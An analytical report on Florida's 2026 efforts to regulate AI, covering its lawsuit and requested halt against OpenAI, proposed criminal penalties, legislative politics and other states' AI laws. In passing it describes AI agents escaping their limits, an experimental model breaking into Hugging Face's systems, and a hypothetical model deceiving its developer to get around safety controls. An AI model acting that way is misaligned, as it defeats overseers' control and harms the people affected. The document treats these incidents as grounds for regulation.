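Florida should be able to establish personal jurisdiction over OpenAI for claims about ChatGPT's Florida users. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed people injured in Montana and Minnesota to sue Ford in those states because the company had advertised and sold the same models there, even though it had designed, built and first sold the cars involved elsewhere. OpenAI likewise offers ChatGPT to Floridians and takes payment from some of them.

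Jurisdiction over the development claim is less certain. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people from other states could not sue a company in California over pills they had bought and taken elsewhere, even though the company did a lot of business in California. Each claim needs its own connection to the state. OpenAI could argue that the breach of Hugging Face's systems, or the training of a model that no Floridian has used, has no such connection to Florida.

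The claim against Altman faces the objection that he made his decisions in California. But that may matter little for the injunction, because an order against a Florida defendant also binds its officers who have notice of it. An injunction against OpenAI would therefore restrain Altman as chief executive even if the court dismissed him from the case.

If the court has jurisdiction over OpenAI, the location of the work is not a complete defense. Judges have long been able to order a party before them to act, or stop acting, in another place. But the Constitution limits how far one state may use that power to govern conduct in another.

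The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on pork. The producers had argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Court refused to treat that as a general rule, since many ordinary state laws affect businesses elsewhere. California's law covered only pork sold in the state, and it treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike.

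*Ross* would help Florida defend an order about which models OpenAI may offer to Floridians. The requested halt is different because it would apply even if OpenAI withdrew from Florida. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an older case about an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions outside the state, including those by people with no connection to Illinois. An order forbidding engineers in San Francisco to train a model would resemble that law more than the condition on pork sales at issue in *Ross*.

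*BMW v. Gore* (1996) helps OpenAI more directly. The Court considered a large punitive award by an Alabama jury over a repainted car sold as new, and held that a state may not impose economic sanctions to change a company's lawful conduct in other states. California permits the training of advanced models. A law it passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans but does not make them stop work until an outside body approves.

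*State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023), by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, argues that state internet laws have become easier to defend because companies can identify where their users are and apply each state's rules only to people there. That reasoning supports the ban on minors and the limits on children's data, but not the halt, because OpenAI cannot stop a model's development only for users in Florida.

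The best argument for the halt is that danger can cross state lines without a sale. An agent that escaped its limits in California could damage a hospital network in Tampa that had never bought anything from OpenAI. *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907) supports the idea that a state may act against such threats. The US Supreme Court agreed that Georgia could obtain an injunction against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying forests and crops across the border. But Georgia had sued in the Supreme Court, not in one of its own county courts, and could show damage that had already occurred.

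All of these arguments assume that Congress stays silent, since a federal preemption law could take the question away from the court.

### How the state would enforce an order

If OpenAI disobeyed an injunction, the Highlands County judge could hold it in civil contempt and fine it until it complied. A fine would have to be very large to change the company's decisions. Fines of $1 million a day would total $365 million in a year, about 0.04 percent of the $850 billion that Uthmeier says OpenAI is worth.

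California's courts would not have to enforce a temporary injunction from Florida, because the US Constitution requires states to respect one another's final judgments, and a temporary injunction is not final. Florida also could not readily have Altman arrested in California for civil contempt, because extradition is for people charged with crimes.

The state would also have to check whether OpenAI was obeying the order. Outsiders cannot see what a company is training, whereas anyone can open ChatGPT and see whether it says "I". The judge would need an independent monitor with access to OpenAI's records, and OpenAI would object on grounds of trade secrecy and security.

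A company of OpenAI's size would be much more likely to appeal the order than to defy it. OpenAI could immediately ask Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal, which covers Highlands County, to suspend the order during the appeal. The two sides could also settle. OpenAI might accept outside testing of its models and stronger protections for minors, and it could agree to conditions on its work in California that a Florida judge might have no power to impose.

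## New bills and new leaders for the 2027 session

On 8 September 2026, three weeks before he asked a court to halt OpenAI's model development, Uthmeier proposed a law that would let Florida prosecute companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027, after DeSantis leaves office. The state House, which twice refused to consider DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights in 2026, already has a new speaker who wants to act on AI.

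### Criminal penalties for AI companies

Uthmeier announced the proposal in Tampa before anyone had drafted a bill, as Perry (2026) reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the proposal would apply to companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that participates in a crime, including those with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

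This description covers many companies besides OpenAI. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model distributes an AI system, and an app store perhaps does too. Uthmeier said the law might also extend to social media companies that use AI in ways that lead to crimes, Espy reported. OpenAI clearly has practical control over ChatGPT, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, has much less. The developer chose how to train the model but cannot restore safeguards that a user has removed.

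The penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and, after a conviction, suspension of the company's business in Florida. Uthmeier acknowledged that the state "can't lock up a company behind bars", and Florida's ordinary criminal fines are small for a large business. The maximum for manslaughter is $10,000, or double the defendant's gain or the victim's financial loss if that is higher. The general sentencing law provides no fine for first-degree murder, because the only penalties are death and life imprisonment. If Uthmeier won a murder conviction against OpenAI today, the judge could order the company to compensate the victims but could impose little else.

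Suspending a company's business is less novel. Florida's racketeering law already lets a judge revoke an out-of-state corporation's authority to do business in the state, but only for a pattern of crimes in which its management was involved. The new proposal would apparently allow a suspension after a single conviction. A suspension would also affect everyone in Florida who uses the product lawfully.

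The Capitolist reported that Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. How much the proposal changes the law depends mainly on that requirement, because the lack of any evidence of intent is the main obstacle to charging OpenAI with murder under the existing law on aiding a crime. Uthmeier said his office was examining how aware executives were of the crimes and "what intentionality was there", but he was describing his current investigation, so the remark only hints at what the new law would require.

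### A killing planned with a chatbot app

Suppose a man uses a chatbot app that a small Florida company built on a large developer's model. He asks whether neighbors could hear a gunshot and how to dispose of a body. The app answers both, and the next day he shoots a business partner. The Capitolist reports that the man accused of killing two University of South Florida doctoral students allegedly asked ChatGPT similar questions. In April, Uthmeier added that case to his criminal investigation of OpenAI.

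Under existing law, neither company would be guilty of murder unless someone there intended the killing. Under Uthmeier's proposal, prosecutors could try to charge both, because the small company distributed the app and the developer controlled the model's training. Their chances would depend on the state of mind the legislature chose:

| State of mind | What prosecutors would have to prove | Probable result |
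| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Someone at the company wanted the killing to happen | No conviction |
| Knowledge | Someone knew what this user was planning and let the app keep helping him | No conviction, unless an employee had read the conversation |
| Recklessness | Managers knew of a serious risk that the app would help killers and ignored it | Depends on internal warnings and test results |
| Negligence | Managers should have known of the risk | Conviction possible if other companies had safeguards that this one lacked |
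| None (strict liability) | The app's answers helped the killer | Conviction possible even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution |

A law requiring intent would change little except the penalties. Strict liability would change the most but would also be the easiest version to challenge. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents. The Court feared that sellers would stock only what they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats. If a court treated a chatbot's answers as speech, OpenAI could use both decisions to argue that Florida must prove a guilty state of mind.

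The legislature could not avoid this problem by leaving a state-of-mind requirement out of the bill. Florida courts often read a knowledge requirement into criminal statutes that do not mention one, as the Florida Supreme Court did for drug possession in *Chicone v. State* (1996). The legislature later explicitly removed part of that requirement, and the court upheld the change.

Recklessness looks like the most workable standard, since it would reach a company that ignored its own safety staff without punishing one that had been careful. But it could discourage companies from testing their products for dangerous uses, because a company that never did so would have fewer internal warnings for prosecutors to find. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the tests.

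They would also have to define what it means to participate in a crime. If the man asked how to dispose of the body only after the shooting, the app did not help him kill anyone. Under existing law, a person who helps a criminal escape is an accessory after the fact only if the helper knows about the crime. Coding tools raise a similar question. State law enforcement commissioner Mark Glass said that people with little or no experience were using AI to create malware, according to Espy. A programmer who asks for code that encrypts every file on a computer may want to protect the files or hold them for ransom.

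Uthmeier said that the Florida State University gunman's questions should at least have prompted a warning to the police, who could then have assessed the threat. The legislature could pass a narrower law that requires companies to report specific threats and punishes those that knowingly fail to do so. This rule would be clearer for companies than a general ban on participating in crimes.

A duty to report would reduce users' privacy. OpenAI said in April that it would keep prioritizing safety while balancing "privacy and other civil liberties", Perry reported. Companies afraid of prosecution would probably also report many harmless conversations. If Floridians had 10 million chatbot conversations a day and a company's software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the police would receive 1,000 false reports daily.

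### How the proposal compares with the 2026 bill

SB 482, the AI Bill of Rights, died with the previous legislature, so a member would have to file it again for 2027. SB 482 would have set duties for companies in advance and enforced them with civil penalties. Uthmeier's proposal, as he has described it, would set no duties in advance. Instead, a prosecutor or jury would decide after a crime whether a company's safeguards had been good enough.

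The criminal proposal could fill one gap in SB 482, which did not expressly require companies to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide. Deliberately helping someone commit suicide is already manslaughter in Florida. If the new law covered that offense, a company could be prosecuted when its chatbot gave such help to a user of any age. Uthmeier has cited chatbots that encouraged users to kill themselves as a reason for acting, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026).

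Federal law would be more likely to preempt a new criminal statute than a prosecution under Florida's ordinary homicide law, because the new statute would single out AI. If Congress suspended state laws on AI development, a company could argue that punishing it for how it trained a model regulates development, even if the state prosecutes only after a crime in Florida.

Uthmeier also said he would work with the Florida Board of Medicine on rules for chatbots and the unlicensed practice of medicine. According to Espy, he said his office had identified people who followed AI-generated medical recommendations and suffered ill effects. Practicing medicine without a license is already a felony in Florida, so the hard part is deciding when a chatbot is practicing medicine. Telling a particular user to change their insulin dose is closer to what a doctor does than explaining diabetes in general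 terms, as a textbook would.

Florida has some legal precedent for regulating personal advice. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the state's licensing requirement for dietitians in a case brought by a health coach who sold individual dietary advice. The court held that the requirement regulated professional conduct and only incidentally affected speech. But the US Supreme Court has been reluctant to let states avoid First Amendment scrutiny by labeling advice as conduct, so the same reasoning might not protect a rule on chatbots' answers.

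### The House changes its position

The House had earlier chosen to study AI and wait for Congress. Then-Speaker Daniel Perez set aside the last committee week before the 2026 session as "Artificial Intelligence Week", according to *Florida House to Assess Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence on State* (Costeines, 2025). He wrote in a memo announcing the week that AI might open "new economic vistas" but could also harm emotionally vulnerable users.

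In April 2026, Perez said that if the federal government failed to pass legislation, "the state's got to do what we have to do", and he signaled that his successor, Sam Garrison, would address the issue, the Miami Herald reported. Congress had still passed no general AI law when Garrison took over in November.

Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, urged the House to act quickly on the dangers of AI in his first speech as speaker on 17 November. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) contrasted the speech with the chamber's two years of deference to Washington. Garrison had also agreed with Perez in the spring that AI was a federal matter. In January, however, he had predicted that AI policy would be "probably the biggest area of tension" apart from property taxes (Jax Today, *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session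 begins*, 2026).

His main reason for urgency was that AI systems might improve themselves so rapidly that people could no longer understand or control them. He told members that this was "not science fiction" and that many people in the technology industry expect it within a year or two, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

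This danger is very different from the ones Florida's AI bills have addressed. Parental consent for chatbot accounts would not slow an AI system that was redesigning itself, and a criminal law that applies after an offense might come too late. A state law aimed at self-improving AI would have to regulate how companies develop models, and would face the objections OpenAI can raise to Uthmeier's requested halt, including that most of the work happens in California. Garrison may therefore find it easier to pass a bill on chatbots and children than one on the danger he described.

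He also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to examine AI and other new technologies and to oversee the state's own technology services. This should make it easier for AI bills to get a hearing than in 2026, when the House version of the governor's bill never left a subcommittee. Much will depend on who chairs the new committee, and Garrison's 5 November memo on new House committees did not name their chairs (Sexton, 2026, *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption*).

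The new Senate president, Jim Boyd of Bradenton, put the cost of living first, calling it "imperative that we tackle affordability" but giving few details. *Affordability and AI are on the agenda* (Goñi-Lessan and Roher, 2026) reported that the new leaders also pledged to guard against the effects of AI. Boyd, a senator in 2026, did not vote against the AI Bill of Rights either time the Senate passed it. Because it passed by large majorities, the new speaker is a bigger change for an AI bill than the new Senate president.

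House Democrats may also support an AI bill. Their new leader, Christine Hunschofsky of Parkland, sponsored one in 2026. She leads 50 members in a chamber of 120, the largest Democratic group in decades. Garrison can pass a bill without them, but their votes would matter if some Republicans sided with Trump against state regulation.

Legislators will have to divide their time between AI and property taxes. More than 60 percent of voters approved Amendment 3, which raises the homestead exemption from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028. Garrison said it would cost local governments an estimated $12 billion. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) reports that the legislature expects to hold a special session on the amendment. Legislators could take up AI in that session only if the official call included it, the governor added it, or two-thirds of the members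 of each chamber agreed.

Proposed changes to the House rules could also affect AI bills. One would set earlier filing deadlines, leaving less time to turn Uthmeier's announcement into a detailed criminal statute. Another would let the House rewrite and pass a bill on the same day. That would be particularly risky for an AI bill, because a few words about the required state of mind could determine which companies face prosecution. Representative Gallop Franklin, a Tallahassee Democrat, objected to the changes.

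### What depends on the next governor

According to The Miami Focal, Republicans narrowly held the governor's office and the Cabinet, which includes the attorney general, in the November 2026 elections. Democrats gained several seats elsewhere by campaigning on the rising cost of living.

DeSantis was the main advocate for the AI Bill of Rights, so the bill needs a new one once he leaves office in January 2027. His successor could put it on the agenda of a special session, as DeSantis did in April. A governor who preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government could veto a bill. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 80 in the House if every member voted. The 70 House members outside the Democratic caucus could not override a veto alone.

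The next governor will also influence how existing laws and proposals work in practice. Governors appoint the members of the Public Service Commission, which decides whether utilities' tariffs protect households from the costs of data centers. They also appoint the Board of Medicine, and Uthmeier wants the board's help with chatbots that give medical advice.

The lawsuit against OpenAI and the criminal investigation of the company depend much less on the governor, because Florida elects its attorney general separately and the governor cannot order the attorney general to drop the suit. An attorney general could settle the suit, narrow it or withdraw the request to halt model development without the legislature's approval.

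### Conviction and political ambition

DeSantis had both principled and political reasons for regulating AI, and the evidence does not clearly separate them. His record supports the view that he acted from conviction. He signed laws against social media companies in 2021 and 2024, before chatbots became a major political issue in Florida. He kept pressing for AI legislation after two defeats, even though this meant disagreeing with Trump, the most powerful figure in his party. In September 2026 he still wanted controls on AI after Trump posted that he himself was the only "guardrail" needed (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers*).

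The same record could also reflect political ambition. DeSantis could not seek another consecutive term as governor, but he ran for president in 2024 and could do so again. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described him as having "carved out a lane as an AI skeptic" and treated Florida's dispute as a preview of Republican campaign messages. A politician who wants to stand out from rivals may benefit from opposing Trump on an issue where Republican voters distrust the industry, so DeSantis's opposition is weaker evidence of conviction than it first appears.

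In Uthmeier's case, the timing supports the political explanation more strongly. DeSantis had appointed him, and he was seeking a full term in 2026. He announced the criminal penalties the day after Labor Day, eight weeks before the election, although he had no bill and the legislature was not due to consider one for six months. *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026) reported that Florida's leaders stepped up their efforts against technology companies that week as campaigns intensified. He asked the court to halt OpenAI's work five weeks before the election.

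But Uthmeier had opened the investigation of OpenAI in April and sued in June, and the request to halt development followed recent reports about AI agents escaping their limits. An official who sincerely feared those incidents would also have acted in September. His actions after the election will be better evidence of his sincerity, because drafting a precise criminal statute and gathering testimony for the injunction bring far less publicity than announcing them.

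Campaign money gave Florida politicians a reason to avoid the issue. A candidate who campaigned against AI companies risked an opponent getting a donation like the $5 million that a pro-AI committee gave Byron Donalds in March 2026. Garrison gave his speech two weeks after the election, so it is harder to explain as a bid for votes, though he may have had later campaigns in mind.

Politicians' motives could affect whether a new law survives in court. When Judge Hinkle found that Florida's 2021 social media law targeted particular viewpoints, he relied partly on what DeSantis and legislators had said about it. If the sponsors of an AI bill called it a way to punish companies for their politics, those companies would have similar evidence.

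## How Florida's record compares with other states'

Florida has been aggressive in its AI litigation but not in its statutes. As of early December 2026, it had no law on how developers build or test AI models, while California had one in force and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January. Florida also does not appear to have won a judgment or settlement against an AI company. But it had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models, a more severe remedy than any that California, New York, Colorado, Texas or Utah is known to have sought in court.

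### Why two descriptions of Florida differ

PYMNTS called Florida an aggressive regulator on 30 October 2026, but the Florida State University College of Law had earlier placed the state in "a middle ground responsive to identifiable harms". In another piece, the law school wrote that other states had taken "more aggressive" steps, and named California, Colorado and New York.

The school apparently wrote that second piece between late January and mid-February 2026, while SB 482, the governor's AI Bill of Rights, was still in Senate committees. Uthmeier did not announce the criminal investigation of OpenAI until April, and he did not ask for the halt to model development until late September.

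The law school compared legislation, while PYMNTS counted lawsuits and proposals as well as enacted requirements. By the school's measure, little has changed since February. Florida has passed a data center law that does not mention AI and raised the penalties for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the state House never voted on the AI Bill of Rights. The school's description of Florida's statutes is still roughly right, and PYMNTS's would have been much harder to defend in February.

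### AI statutes in the other states

*Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), by students at the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, sorts state AI bills into five themes, such as child safety and deepfakes, and lists the states that had passed the most under each. Florida appears in none of the lists. California appears in all five, with 18 bills in total, and Texas in four, with 11.

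The students describe their data as preliminary, and the lists probably understate Florida's activity. The deepfake list includes states that passed a single bill but leaves out Florida, which enacted two laws on altered sexual images that year. Adding both would still leave Florida far behind California, and the content of the laws shows the difference more clearly than the count.

California's frontier model law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers of the most capable models must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the firm says. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed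 up a system for independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

A separate California law covers companion chatbots. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. Florida's SB 482 would have been stricter on parental consent and reminders but weaker on suicide content.

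Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law) requires them to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

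The act also covers models that the public cannot yet use. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, as published by Public.Law, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This matters to Uthmeier's case for a halt because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was experimental. Florida has no comparable reporting requirement.

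New York also requires chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to suicidal ideation, according to StateScoop. By early November 2026, Hochul had signed further restrictions on children's use of chatbots, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. These are apparently the protections that *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) says will begin in June 2027.

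Colorado is no longer a good example of a strict state. Its 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The state had abandoned those rules by July 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department challenged them in court. Florida State University's comparison refers to Colorado's "forthcoming rules", so it is out of date on this point.

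The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Because the act requires intent, a company whose chatbot helps a gunman by accident has not violated it. Uthmeier would therefore have nearly the same difficulty under the Texas act as he has under Florida's murder law.

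Utah requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose this without being asked in high-risk interactions. A second law requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to identify them as AI, bars the suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information, and limits advertising in the conversations.

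| State and law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, frontier models | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California, companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
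| Texas, AI governance act | In force since January 2026 | $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured |
| Utah, AI disclosure and mental health chatbots | In force since 2024 and 2025 | $2,500 per violation |
| Florida, general consumer law (FDUTPA) | In force since 1973 | $10,000 per willful violation |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

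The maximum penalties per violation are a poor guide to how much a company might have to pay. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) ties the RAISE Act's penalties to failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident, and a company is unlikely to commit many of these. Under FDUTPA, the number of violations can grow with the number of users. A developer would have to violate the RAISE Act 68 times to face the $200 million in penalties that FDUTPA could allow for 20,000 children's accounts.

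Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving it to get around safety controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. It would have to tell New York within 72 hours, by 4 March, and California by 16 March. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Skadden, 2026) explains that New York's deadline can start earlier, once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The developer would not have to tell Florida anything. Uthmeier would have to learn of the incident from the news, as he apparently did with many of the incidents in his September motion, or subpoena the company.

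### Enforcement by other attorneys general

Kentucky sued a chatbot company five months before Florida sued OpenAI. Its January 2026 suit alleged that the developer of Character.AI had endangered children. Pennsylvania has also taken action against that company. *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported a law firm's view that the Pennsylvania case was a landmark in policing AI products that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals. Uthmeier raised a similar concern in September when he proposed rules on chatbots and the unlicensed practice of medicine.

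Utah sued Snap in June 2025, two months after Florida did, but Utah's complaint also covered Snapchat's chatbot, My AI.

Some states have already obtained results:

- Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals and had allegedly exaggerated their accuracy. The company paid no penalty but agreed to disclose more about the tools' limits.
- Texas also obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over facial recognition. It relied partly on a 2009 law on biometric data, so the case shows what a precise older statute can achieve against a newer use of technology.
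- Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million in July 2025 from Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that the company's automated lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

Florida's gains so far are mostly procedural. It got its OpenAI and Snap cases returned to state court, and an appeals court found its social media law probably valid. Texas is well ahead in cases won against companies using AI. But Florida's main cases are newer, and a contested suit against a company as large as OpenAI would normally take years.

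There is no clear evidence that another state had followed Florida in suing OpenAI by early December 2026. Other states have put pressure on the company through steps such as the coalition's letter and Alabama's subpoena over the Hugging Face breach.

California and Delaware had obtained more from OpenAI than Florida had, without suing it. OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the two states' attorneys general could object when the company wanted to restructure. Florida had no such leverage because OpenAI did not need its consent. California and Delaware let the change go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI made several commitments, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit could stop a model's release. This is weaker than the outside approval Uthmeier wants, because OpenAI's own directors sit on the committee, but OpenAI agreed to it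 more than a year before any Florida court could rule on his request.

New York is preparing for regular enforcement. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on 17 November 2026. StateScoop reported that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, help enforce the state's chatbot and intimate image laws, and give technical support to the office's other investigators. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that James was still hiring staff.

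Large frontier developers must register with a second New York office by 1 January 2027 and pay for the state's oversight. The New York State Senate's text of the act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure. That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but registration gives officials a list of the companies they regulate and funds to regulate them. Florida's SB 482 died, so Uthmeier's department did not get the extra staff it had requested to enforce it.

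### How severe the remedies are

Uthmeier is pursuing unusually severe measures. He wants to halt OpenAI's model development, is conducting a criminal investigation over a mass shooting, and has proposed a law that would let a court suspend a convicted company's business in Florida. None of the AI laws enacted in the other five states lets a regulator stop a company from training a model.

New York may come close. In late October 2026, a month after Uthmeier's motion, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, including those that had not released a product. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would:

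- require examiners licensed by the state to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments;
- make companies report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated;
- let the state limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research, when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risks;
- let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

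The new bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* (2026). A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. The RAISE Act as enacted sets the $3 million maximum for each later violation, not for each day. The new bill will expire with New York's legislative term at the end of 2026 unless it passes first, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again in January.

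New York's proposed limit on computing power resembles the halt Uthmeier has requested, and much of its effect would also fall outside the state. The New York sponsors want the legislature to define the danger and create expert examiners before anyone enforces a limit. Uthmeier wants a trial judge to act now, with no Florida agency to approve the safeguards. That makes his request more aggressive, but it is also less likely to succeed.

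### The governors' plan

Florida's governor has had no visible role in the main effort to coordinate state AI policy. Maryland Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, announced on 1 October 2026 that he was forming a bipartisan group with Indiana Governor Mike Braun, a Republican. Moore argued that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while the federal government failed to act (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

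The group published its principles on 22 November. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) names Moore, Braun, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah as the four leaders. DeSantis is not one of them. Moore had said that other governors from both parties planned to take part, but it is unclear whether they include DeSantis. He leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether Florida has any lasting role.

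Under the plan, the federal government would deal with national and international risks, and states would keep the power to protect their residents. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, writes that the plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. The governors want rules to match credible, evidence-based risks, avoid duplication and not favor large companies over small ones. The principles have no legal force and are meant partly to influence the next Congress.

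Florida's measures only partly fit this division. Parental consent, age checks and action against misleading advertising are the kind of protection the governors would leave to states. But the halt Uthmeier requested concerns the danger that an OpenAI agent might attack a power grid, a national risk that the plan assigns mainly to Washington. SB 482's hourly notice also fits poorly with the governors' concern for small companies, because it had no exemption for them.

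The plan also makes Florida look less unusual than PYMNTS suggested when it called the state's lead role "unlikely". Braun and Cox are Republicans, and so are the governors who signed the Texas and Utah AI laws. It is unusual, however, for a Republican attorney general to ask a court to stop a leading American company's research.

### Regulating by lawsuit and by statute

Uthmeier did not need a vote to sue OpenAI, but six months later he was still waiting for a ruling on whether his claims are valid. California's frontier law took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and the largest developers had to comply immediately. Statutes can also be slow. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul signed it, and Colorado abandoned its main rules about two years after adopting them.

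A lawsuit can also address past conduct. Uthmeier can seek penalties for claims OpenAI made about ChatGPT in 2024 under a law that already applied at the time, while a statute passed in 2027 would normally govern only later conduct.

Statutes usually reach more companies than lawsuits do. The RAISE Act will apply to every developer that meets its thresholds, while an injunction would bind only OpenAI. But a small company could run a harmful companion chatbot without meeting the Act's definition of a frontier developer, and FDUTPA, which applies to businesses of any size, would still cover it. A settlement with OpenAI might also influence competitors that want to avoid a similar suit.

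The two methods also produce different information. Transparency laws depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. This evidence may be the most valuable part of Florida's case even if the state does not get the halt. But judges often let companies keep such documents confidential, and officials usually get them long after the harm. New York's proposed examiners would inspect the companies regularly, without waiting for an accident.

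Companies that want to know in advance what to do have the strongest reason to prefer statutes. A large developer can read the RAISE Act, publish a safety framework, register, set up a system for reporting incidents within 72 hours and check that it follows its own framework. The Texas act gives a company 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies it, and offers a defense to companies that find problems through their own testing and follow a recognized federal risk framework.

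Florida offers no equivalent. A cautious chatbot company could check ages, get parents' consent for children under 13, and remove any safety claim it could not prove. These steps would address much of the complaint against OpenAI. But no official could confirm that they were enough, and a judge might still find something else about the product unfair. The cure period in SB 482 would have given companies some protection, but the bill died.

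The Florida State University College of Law suggested that Florida might attract young companies looking for predictable regulation, because it had avoided sweeping disclosure and licensing rules. The lawsuit weakens that argument, because a company in Florida now has few specific AI duties but could face large penalties under general words such as "unfair". Moving elsewhere would not help much, since FDUTPA can apply to any company that sells to Floridians, whichever state it is in.

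General wording has the advantage of not becoming outdated when the technology changes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, defends transparency rules partly because AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules to keep up. It argues that such laws hold developers to their own safety commitments. Florida's deception claim would similarly punish OpenAI for describing ChatGPT as safer than it is. The weakness of both approaches is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The RAISE Act limits this by listing subjects that a safety framework must cover.

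Whether the attorney general has democratic authority to regulate AI through lawsuits depends on the order he seeks. Florida's voters elect the attorney general, and the legislature deliberately wrote FDUTPA in broad terms and told judges to apply it. A suit over misleading safety claims or children's data carries out that instruction. He has much less democratic authority to seek a halt to model development, since no Florida legislature has voted to require outside approval of AI models, and the House would not consider even a milder bill about chatbots.

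People outside Florida would also have no say in a court order that affected them. California's frontier law has national effects too, but legislators debated it publicly and can amend it if it works badly. A judge hears mainly from the parties and has to decide on the evidence they present.

Florida could combine the two methods. If the legislature defined the dangers that justify stopping a model's release in Florida and created a body of qualified examiners, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce their findings. The judge would then apply a standard that legislators had chosen, and companies would know before releasing a model what examiners expected.
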